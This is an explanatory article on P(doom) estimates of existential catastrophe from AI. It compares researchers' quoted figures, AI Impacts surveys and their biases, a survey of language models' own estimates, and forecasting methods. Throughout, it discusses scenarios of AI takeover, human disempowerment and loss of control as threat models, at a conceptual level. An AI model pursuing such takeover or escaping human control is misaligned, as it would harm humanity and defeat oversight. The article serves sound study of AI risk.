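# How likely is an existential catastrophe from advanced AI, and does the risk add up over time?

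## What P(doom) means and why two figures may not be comparable

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, company leaders and forecasters have published figures ranging from below 0.01% to above 99.99%. The term began as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum of the rationalist community, where the programmer Tim Tyler seems to have first used it in a 2009 comment. It spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and prominent AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public.

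On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match what its developers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and said it could happen in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the three posts together. A separate Fortune (2026) article pointed out that more senior people had issued the same warning at least four times since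 2023. It attributed the difference this time to how far the post travelled and how receptive the political climate was.

The three posts make different claims. Coxon gave a deadline about four years away but no probability. Hubinger gave a lower limit on the probability and a period of ten years. Marks used a shorter period and a broader event. The broader event prompted Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, to ask what outcomes could be *similarly* bad.

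Later accounts changed Hubinger's figure further. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later restated the figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030", combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "greater than" and said the danger applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not set. These changes matter because a ten per cent risk over four years is much more alarming than the same risk over ten years, and a figure that applies only if safeguards are missing is less alarming than one that already allows for them.

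### Event, cause, horizon and conditions

To interpret someone's P(doom), a reader needs to know which event it refers to, what causes that event, the period it covers, and what conditions it assumes. Speakers often leave out two or three of these.

The event is the most loosely defined part of a P(doom) estimate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their own future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes extinction, disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, because humanity could not recover its potential from any of them. It uses "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but still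 allows recovery. The mathematician Gowers (2026) uses the narrowest definition in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of existential risk, means only extinction by AI.

The choice of outcome can change the answer several-fold. According to Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?*, AI specialists in one forecasting project gave a 3% chance that AI causes extinction and a 12% chance that it sets off events killing at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. A journalist could report either figure as their P(doom). Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, so the probability of existential catastrophe must be at least as high as that of extinction. But the forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as more than 10% of living people dying within five years, which need not be existential. For example,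 an engineered plague could kill 15% of people and then burn out. The definition also leaves out some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent AI takeover in which no one dies.

The cause matters because AI can contribute to a disaster in different ways. Grey and Segerie separate misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its makers did not want. They add systemic risks, such as the slow concentration of power, that no single actor intends. Someone who worries about rogue systems may leave out a terrorist who designs a virus with an AI's help, while someone else counts the virus because it would not exist without AI. Their estimates then cover different sets of risks, and neither set is the correct one.

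The horizon is the period that an estimate covers, such as the next decade, the years up to 2100, or all future time. A figure with a horizon is a cumulative risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens within that period. Cumulative risk can only rise or stay level as the horizon lengthens, so one person can consistently estimate 5% by 2036, 15% by 2100 and 40% for all time. Gowers mentions a 30% chance of death within five years as a view that some circles would not find extreme. That is a much stronger claim than a 30% chance with no date.

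Conditions are what the speaker assumes. A conditional estimate is a probability given on an assumption, for example that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed death within 5 to 10 years, death within 80 to 200 years, death shortly after AGI and death shortly after superintelligence as four readings of the same term, with about ten more to follow. The conditional and unconditional versions fit together like this, where the upright bar means "given":

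P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(doom | no AGI)

If nearly all the danger comes through AGI, the last term is close to zero, and the overall figure is roughly the conditional figure multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives.

A P(doom) estimate can also be conditional on how people respond to the risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded on a podcast that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. On that reasoning, the probability of catastrophe if nobody reacts could be very large while the overall probability stays modest. One person could quote the first figure and another the second without necessarily disagreeing.

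### One person, several figures

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, has published estimates detailed enough to show that even one person's figures may not be comparable. In April 2023 he published a list of best guesses, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover, in which systems that do not share human values end up governing the world. Of that 22%, 15 percentage points were for systems that humans build and 7 were for even smarter systems that AI builds later.

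He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI able to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same ten years. That total combines his 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths from other causes, and another 15 for failures like a permanent dystopia. The ten years start when powerful AI arrives, not on a calendar date, so neither the 20% nor the 46% is the probability of a catastrophe by a particular year.

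Christiano put the chance of an irreversibly bad future near 50% and the chance of mass death much lower. On 3 May 2023, Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* reported his figure for a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. The same day, a British newspaper put 50% in its headline. The two figures can differ without Christiano having changed his mind or been misquoted.

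A single number would also hide disagreement about how likely an AI takeover is to kill most people. Christiano puts the probability of a takeover at 22% and of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, so he thinks a takeover is about as likely as not to leave most people alive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that permanent disempowerment "would plausibly lead to human extinction", either because the systems intend it or as a side effect of other goals. Treating extinction and disempowerment as one event makes little difference to the estimate of somebody who thinks takeover almost always kills, but it doubles Christiano's from 11% to 22%.

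His estimates changed most with the conditions attached to them. His original figures allowed for the efforts people will make to prevent disaster. When a reader pressed him on what he would say if nobody made any effort, he raised his 15% for takeover by human-built systems to about 50%, and to 80 or 90% for eventual takeover if the neglect went on indefinitely. He doubted that this condition was fully coherent, though, because it is hard to say exactly what "no effort" would look like at companies that want their products to work.

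### Degrees of belief, and how to average them

All of these numbers are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. An airline's accident rate, by contrast, is a frequency, measured by counting flights and crashes. Nobody can measure the risk from superintelligence this way, because we can't observe other species that built it and count how many died out. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) rightly added that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements.

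The meaning of a credence comes from the bets it would justify. Someone who thinks a team has a 20% chance of winning should accept odds of 4 to 1 against it, even if the two sides have never met and there are no past results to count. *What is "p(doom)"?* makes this comparison and gives the main reason for using numbers, which is that words can hide differences. "I'm optimistic" may mean a P(doom) below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage implies an expertise nobody has.

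Such credences are also unstable. Christiano said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, with no new evidence in between, and he asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. The gap between 15% and 22% in his list therefore shows how he divides up the possibilities, but not how precisely he knows their probabilities.

Much of the shock in September 2026 came from people hearing a degree of belief as if it were a measured frequency. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put it. The comparison is partly fair, because if Hubinger means what he wrote, he should be as reluctant to see superintelligence built as a passenger would be to board that plane. But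 the plane's crash rate would be based on past crashes, and a few more test flights would confirm or correct it, whereas Hubinger's estimate has no comparable record or test.

When many people give credences, the combined figure depends heavily on which average is used. Suppose nine people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean, the total divided by nine, is 16%. Answers about doom are usually skewed like this, with most of them low and a few much higher. The high answers raise the mean but barely affect the median. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%.

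Both averages are valid. The median describes the typical respondent, while the mean is the probability an outsider would adopt if she trusted every respondent equally. The mean depends heavily on the few highest answers. Removing the one answer of 90% from the example lowers it from 16% to below 7%.

### The best-known public figures

Hubinger's statement is among the more complete. It specifies the event ("kill all humans") and the period ("within the next decade"), but the cause has to be inferred. Manx Radio reported that he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising when AI builds a smarter version of itself. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how such a system would wipe people out.

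Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given at least three figures. The most widely quoted is a 10 to 20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades, which The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* repeats. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two more. Hinton said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that "these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". But in a question session in April 2024, he put the risk of "the existential threat" above 50%.

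Hinton's 50% is his own impression, and his 10 to 20% is where he ends up after allowing for the views of people who disagree with him, so the gap is not mainly due to different time horizons. None of the four specifications covers this adjustment, which affects any comparison of experts. Two people with the same private view can publish very different numbers if one defers to colleagues and the other reports raw judgement. Hinton has also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

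Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given figures for P(doom) without precisely defining the outcome. When Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his P(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). His earlier estimate, quoted by Scher and colleagues, was a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase necessarily means extinction. Yet Axios had by then defined P(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and listed Amodei at 10 to 25% under that definition.

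Elon Musk's number has changed in the same way, from the top of a range to a single estimate. Axios reports that he put the risk that AI could destroy the world "as high as 20%", while Windows Central reports that he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 20%.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is at the low end. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts his estimate at less than 0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping humanity out. Axios quotes a looser comparison, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The two may not express the same belief, because someone who put nuclear holocaust at 10% could call a 1% risk a lot less likely, and 1% is a hundred times the TechRadar figure.

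Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that the danger never stops recurring, is at the other end of the range. Windows Central reports his estimate as 99.9%, Axios as 99.99% and TechRadar as 99.999999%. These imply chances of survival of one in a thousand, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million, which differ far more than the similar-looking percentages suggest.

| Speaker and figure | Event | Cause | Horizon | Conditions |
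| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, over 10% | All humans die | Self-improving superintelligence, from his other remarks | Next decade | None given |
| Hinton, 10% (advice to governments) | Extinction | AI systems, route open | 20 years | None given |
| Hinton, 10–20% | Extinction | AI, any route | Three decades | None given |
| Hinton, over 50% (own impression) | "Existential threat" | None given | None given | None given |
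| Amodei, 10–25% | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | None given | None given | None given |
| Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | None given |
| Musk, up to 20% | AI destroys the world | AI, any route | None given | None given |
| LeCun, under 0.01% | End of humanity | AI, any route | None given | None given |
| Yampolskiy, 99.9% to 99.999999% | End of humanity | AI, any route | None given | None given |

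The last column is the hardest to interpret. An empty cell probably means that the speaker's estimate accounts for everything, including the chance that nobody builds superintelligence and the chance that governments intervene. But the speaker may have assumed that superintelligence would exist and forgotten to say so. Often only the speaker could clarify which.

### Equal figures and unequal ones

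After Hubinger's post, Axios wrote that influential people had echoed his position for years, and cited Hinton's 10 to 20%, Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25%. They did share his alarm, but it is doubtful that they shared his belief about how likely a catastrophe is. For example, someone who accepts Hinton's 10% over twenty years may think that most of the danger lies in the second decade and give just 2% to the first. That person's estimate for the next ten years would differ from Hubinger's by a factor of five or more, even though a newspaper could report both as "10%".

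Conditions can hide an even larger difference. Suppose Anna thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it does, a 50% chance of killing everyone. Ben is certain it will arrive by 2040 but thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Both report a P(doom) of 10% by 2040. If a laboratory then announced that it had built superintelligence, Anna's figure would jump to 50% and Ben's would stay at 10%. They would have disagreed all along about whether to build it, even though their original figures matched.

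People who hold the same belief can also give different figures. Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", as Scher and colleagues quote it, was based partly on a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade. If all the danger he had in mind depended on that happening, his 20% overall is equivalent to 40% given human-level AI within the decade. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that someone creates superintelligence. A colleague who agreed with him completely, and who thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, would give 20% as her P(doom) by that date, so a published list would show them 30 points apart.

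## What surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists report

A survey can clear up some of this confusion, because everyone answers the same question. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their answer was about 5%, which people often report as the chance of extinction alone.

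### Who answered, and what they answered

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They collected about 21,800 names and obtained 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Most of these people build or study machine learning systems and do not work professionally on their risks. Only about one in ten had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

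Nearly every respondent got two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

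Near the end of the survey, Grace and colleagues gave each person one of three versions of the second question at random. In all three, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was future AI advances in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the control version. The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the last column from Grace and colleagues.

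| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" (one of five outcomes) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

None of these rows gives the probability of extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a set of replies to critics that she published in October 2025, Grace wrote that it isn't clear how much of respondents' probability is for literal extinction. She suspected that the share is low, because some of them mentioned other disasters in their written comments. A headline about a 5% chance of extinction therefore probably overstates the median respondent's estimate of that risk.

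The answers are also inconsistent. The median probability that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified loss of control over AI as the cause. The second figure should be lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves, but with hundreds of people in each group, the medians should have come out in the right order. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

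The other mismatch is larger. The mean answer was 9% for the five-outcome question and 16.2% for the general version. The five-outcome question should have drawn higher answers, because it assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives and its worst category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. A likely explanation is that people who must divide 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the good ones, while people who give a single probability do not. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

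In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. When asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many AI researchers seem to think that the public worries for the wrong reasons, and also that there is a small but real chance of disaster.

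Seniority made little difference. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among those who had spent twenty years or more in their current field.

### From 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, the same as in 2016, and the median was 5% again in 2023. But the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

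That fall is odd, because in the same period researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner. In 2022 the combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, that date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. This is close to the result of an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from answers collected in 2012 and 2013. Grace's team had also widened its invitations from two venues to six, but this is unlikely to explain the fall, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two held much the same views as the rest.

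The steady 5% is also less secure than three identical results suggest. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers a very similar five-outcome question and got a median of 2% for the worst outcome, less than half as high. Their 524 respondents had all published at NeurIPS or ICML, the same two conferences that Grace used in 2016 and 2022.

Since October 2025, AI Impacts has published the results of the 2024 wave as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. That wave had about 1,200 fewer respondents than the 2023 wave. Two 2026 papers that compare other groups with AI researchers still use the 2023 answers.

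The 2023 answers may no longer reflect the field's view. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When Grace's team asked researchers in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. The two questions differ too much to establish a trend, since someone can prefer slower progress without wanting anyone to impose it.

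### What happens when the respondents are already worried

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine were 70% or higher. The lowest was 5%, which is the median among the AI researchers.

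The question described nearly the same event as Grace's survey, over a horizon shorter than a century, so the wording can't explain why the median was five times as high. Some attendees interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and said it need not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it after humans in their present form were gone. These interpretations change individual answers considerably, some upward and some downward.

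Most of the gap between safety specialists and other AI researchers probably comes from who chooses to work on safety. People who think AI is likely to end in catastrophe are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so a survey of safety specialists would find high estimates even if their work had taught them nothing about the risk.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 600 put the risk at 1%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 40%, so the median is 1%. More worried researchers are more likely to move into safety work, and 1% of the first group, 5% of the second and 25% of the third do so. The new field has 46 members, with 6 from the first group, 15 from the second and 25 from the third. Its median is 40%, even though nobody has changed their opinion.

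Self-selection can also affect a survey of an event's audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event on the subject, where the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from Grace's general version before it began. The mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers. The paper attributes much of the difference to self-selection, but the organisers had also added a remark about AI development going "unimpeded", which could have raised the answers, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

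A reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier anonymous poll of people working on long-term AI risk, pointed out that three previous surveys had also been anonymous but had produced notably lower estimates. This doesn't fit another explanation sometimes offered, that anonymity raises estimates because worried experts give lower numbers in public than in private.

The safety specialists' answers are still useful despite selection, because some specialists may have become worried by studying the problem. Their higher numbers would then reflect knowledge that other researchers lack. In Grace's data, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. This gap could arise because thinking about the subject raises people's estimates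 or because a high estimate leads people to think about it more. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to record the same people's estimates over several years, starting before they chose a specialism.

The AI researchers are a selected group too. People who become convinced that advanced AI will probably kill everyone have a good reason to stop publishing papers that improve it, and those who stop are no longer invited to the Grace survey. Those who stay have careers, and often shares, that depend on the technology going well. The 5% may therefore be too low for the same kind of reason that the 25% may be too high.

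In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published a Delphi study of 272 experts, meaning that participants could revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's anonymous answers. Its threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction, so a high percentage would not mean that its experts are more pessimistic than Grace's respondents. Its results are best compared with estimates of large disasters from which humanity could recover.

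### The 85% who did not reply

The most common objection to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) is non-response bias, which arises when people who ignore a survey would have answered differently from people who take it. One reader commented that many AI researchers do not seem very concerned about AI risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have given low estimates of the risk.

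Some arithmetic supports the objection. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. With a response rate of 15%, they make up just under 9% of everyone Grace's team invited. For the median of the whole invited group to be 5% or more, at least 49% of those who did not reply would have to hold the same view. If only 45% of them did, a moderate difference from the respondents, the group's median would fall below 5%.

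Grace replied that the response rate was normal or better for a survey of this size, and that a larger survey of AI researchers with similar recruitment got only 4%. That supports her methods but doesn't show that the 85% who didn't respond would agree with the 15% who did. Her stronger reply was that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have skipped the survey because it dealt with extinction. About 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything, but they saw at most the first three pages, and extinction appeared only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. If the subject repelled sceptics, more of them should have quit when they reached it.

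Her team also looked up public information on samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Women, highly cited authors, researchers in industry and people in Asia were all less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would raise the estimate of risk slightly.

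Grace's best evidence that an influx of worried specialists did not produce the headline figure comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. She looked only at those who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which meant the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was also 5%, and they are very unlikely to have joined the survey out of a passion for AI safety.

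This reply rules out the possibility that activists inflated the median. It only partly addresses a second possible bias, which is that researchers who find all talk of superintelligence silly may have been less willing to spend fifteen minutes on any survey about the future of AI. In 2024 Grace's team added a link that let people explain why they were declining, and two of the twelve who used it objected to the consequences they expected such research to have. Twelve responses are too few to settle the question, but they do show that some people decline because of their opinions.

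This problem affects the mean less than the median. If every researcher who did not reply would have answered zero to the general question, the mean for the whole invited group would still be about 2.4%. More than 1,500 people who had published at leading AI venues gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Their answers refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously, which is how Grace most wants people to use the results, but they do not establish what the median AI researcher believes.

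### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a veteran machine learning researcher, objected to the questions as slanted towards existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint about the survey's framing of extinction. A respondent who has never considered whether AI could wipe out humanity may take the question as a sign that experts consider it a serious possibility, and so give a number well above zero.

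Grace's replies answer part of this. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. The five-outcome question gives "extremely good" the same prominence as "extremely bad". It does tell respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which some researchers doubt. But that assumption can't be inflating the results, because the extinction questions don't include it and produced higher means.

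Dietterich still has a point. The mean was 9% when extinction was an example within one of five outcomes, and 14% to 19% when it was the only subject of the question. Asking only about extinction seems to account for some of the higher figure. The median is less sensitive, at 5% in three of the four questions, though people who have no firm view and want a small round number may tend to write 5.

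Critics have also objected that the survey was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk. Grace replied that much of the money went to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 removing a bias to please someone who wanted it there. The anonymised answers and the full list of questions are public, which probably guards against bias better than relying on anyone's motives would.

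### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) raises doubts about all such surveys, because the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. The researchers asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower.

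Karger and colleagues changed both the examples and the format, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Both would push answers down. The lightning example suggests that the right answer may be one in hundreds of thousands. The format also makes very small probabilities easy to express, since adding a zero to the denominator divides the estimate by ten. On a percentage scale, most people think in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%.

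If AI researchers are as suggestible as these graduates, the 5% in Grace's survey could reflect almost any small probability. Grace thinks this is unlikely. She argued that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She added that if 5% really meant a tiny fraction of 1%, the many answers of 10% or 50% would make no sense. She also knew of only one experiment that had found the effect. Finally, researchers who had thought more about AI, and so had presumably come across other low-probability events, gave higher estimates than those who had thought less about it.

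Her argument about rounding is weaker than it looks. The graduates' median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other, so a leap of that kind evidently happens, even if no one can explain it. Her point about the rest of the distribution is better. A person with no opinion could easily write 5% to mean "unlikely", but a person who writes 30% is much less likely to mean one in a million.

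She was also right that a lower answer isn't necessarily more accurate. At 1 in 15 million, extinction from AI would be fifty times less likely than the death by lightning in the example. Even Yann LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% is 1,500 times as high as the graduates' median. Few people who had thought about the question for a few hours would defend an estimate as low as the graduates', and the people who gave it may have been imitating the examples.

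The graduates probably had no settled probability in mind and produced one when asked, so the format of the question strongly influenced their answers. Grace and colleagues expect AI researchers' greater familiarity with numbers to protect them somewhat, but their own survey shows that format affects researchers too. Researchers who had to name a year for a given probability put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who had to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The next wave could easily settle whether format also affects answers about extinction by asking half of the respondents for odds, and it could isolate the effect of the examples by giving them to only some of that half.

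### Asking the machines

Surveys first included language models in November 2026, when Kauk (2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*) asked 241 models from 33 developers Grace's general question, word for word. He queried each model five times at each of its reasoning settings and asked for a probability, a range around it, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

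The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models selected loss of control over AI as the cause in 88% of answers. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, tended to give higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but widened the range around it, mostly upwards.

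Averaging these 241 opinions reduces error only if the respondents' errors are at least partly independent. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average is usually better than most of the individual guesses, because some people guess too high, others too low, and the errors cancel out. But if everyone repeated a wrong number they had read in the newspaper, the average would be wrong by the same amount.

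Statisticians can express this as the number of independent opinions that a group is worth. If there are *n* estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the group's average is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates of the same quality. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 10 opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes to 2. Nobody has measured the correlation for this question, and nobody can while the right answer is unknown, but there are good reasons to think it is high.

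The models learned from much the same text, which probably included Grace's survey, articles about it, and public statements like Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20%. Developers then trained them further with similar methods, which tend to favour moderate, defensible answers. If a model answers 10% because experts are known to say about 10%, its answer adds no evidence beyond the experts' own estimates. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and noted that more of the models may have drawn on such sources in reasoning he did not analyse.

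The models' close agreement is a reason to treat their answers with caution. The researchers disagreed widely because the question is hard and they had approached it from different directions. The models' answers varied only a fifth as much, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Better knowledge of the true risk could produce that pattern, but so could more shared training data, and Kauk's results don't show which explanation is right.

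He left open the possibility that more capable models are starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, which would make the higher figures from expensive models more interesting. He suggested that developers could test this by withholding published estimates from a model's training data and checking whether it still gives about 10%. He also proposed repeating the survey as new models appear. The results will be harder to interpret, because the next models will probably have trained on his paper, and its title states the answer.

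## What trained forecasters predict and how accurate they have been

AI researchers know how AI systems work, but few have a record of predictions that anyone could check. Forecasting tournaments start with people who do. The method goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. According to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this disagreement made Tetlock wonder what "expert" could mean.

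His remedy was to make predictions precise, give them a deadline and score them afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% gets a penalty of 0.04, and one who gave it 20% gets 0.64. Luck evens out over hundreds of questions, and some people still do better than others. Superforecasters are generalists who did unusually well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years.

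These methods don't work for extinction. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) remarks that "set a deadline and wait" is not a satisfactory tactic when the prediction is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to collect winnings from a correct prediction of extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about money should give it a probability of zero. Survival would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If one person gives extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%, they give survival 97% and 99.62%, so survival would favour the second person by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

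### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Forecasters give their own probability and also predict the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. Organisers can score the second number as soon as everyone has answered, rather than waiting until 2100. If the other group's median is 2%, someone who predicted 3% scores better than someone who predicted 10%.

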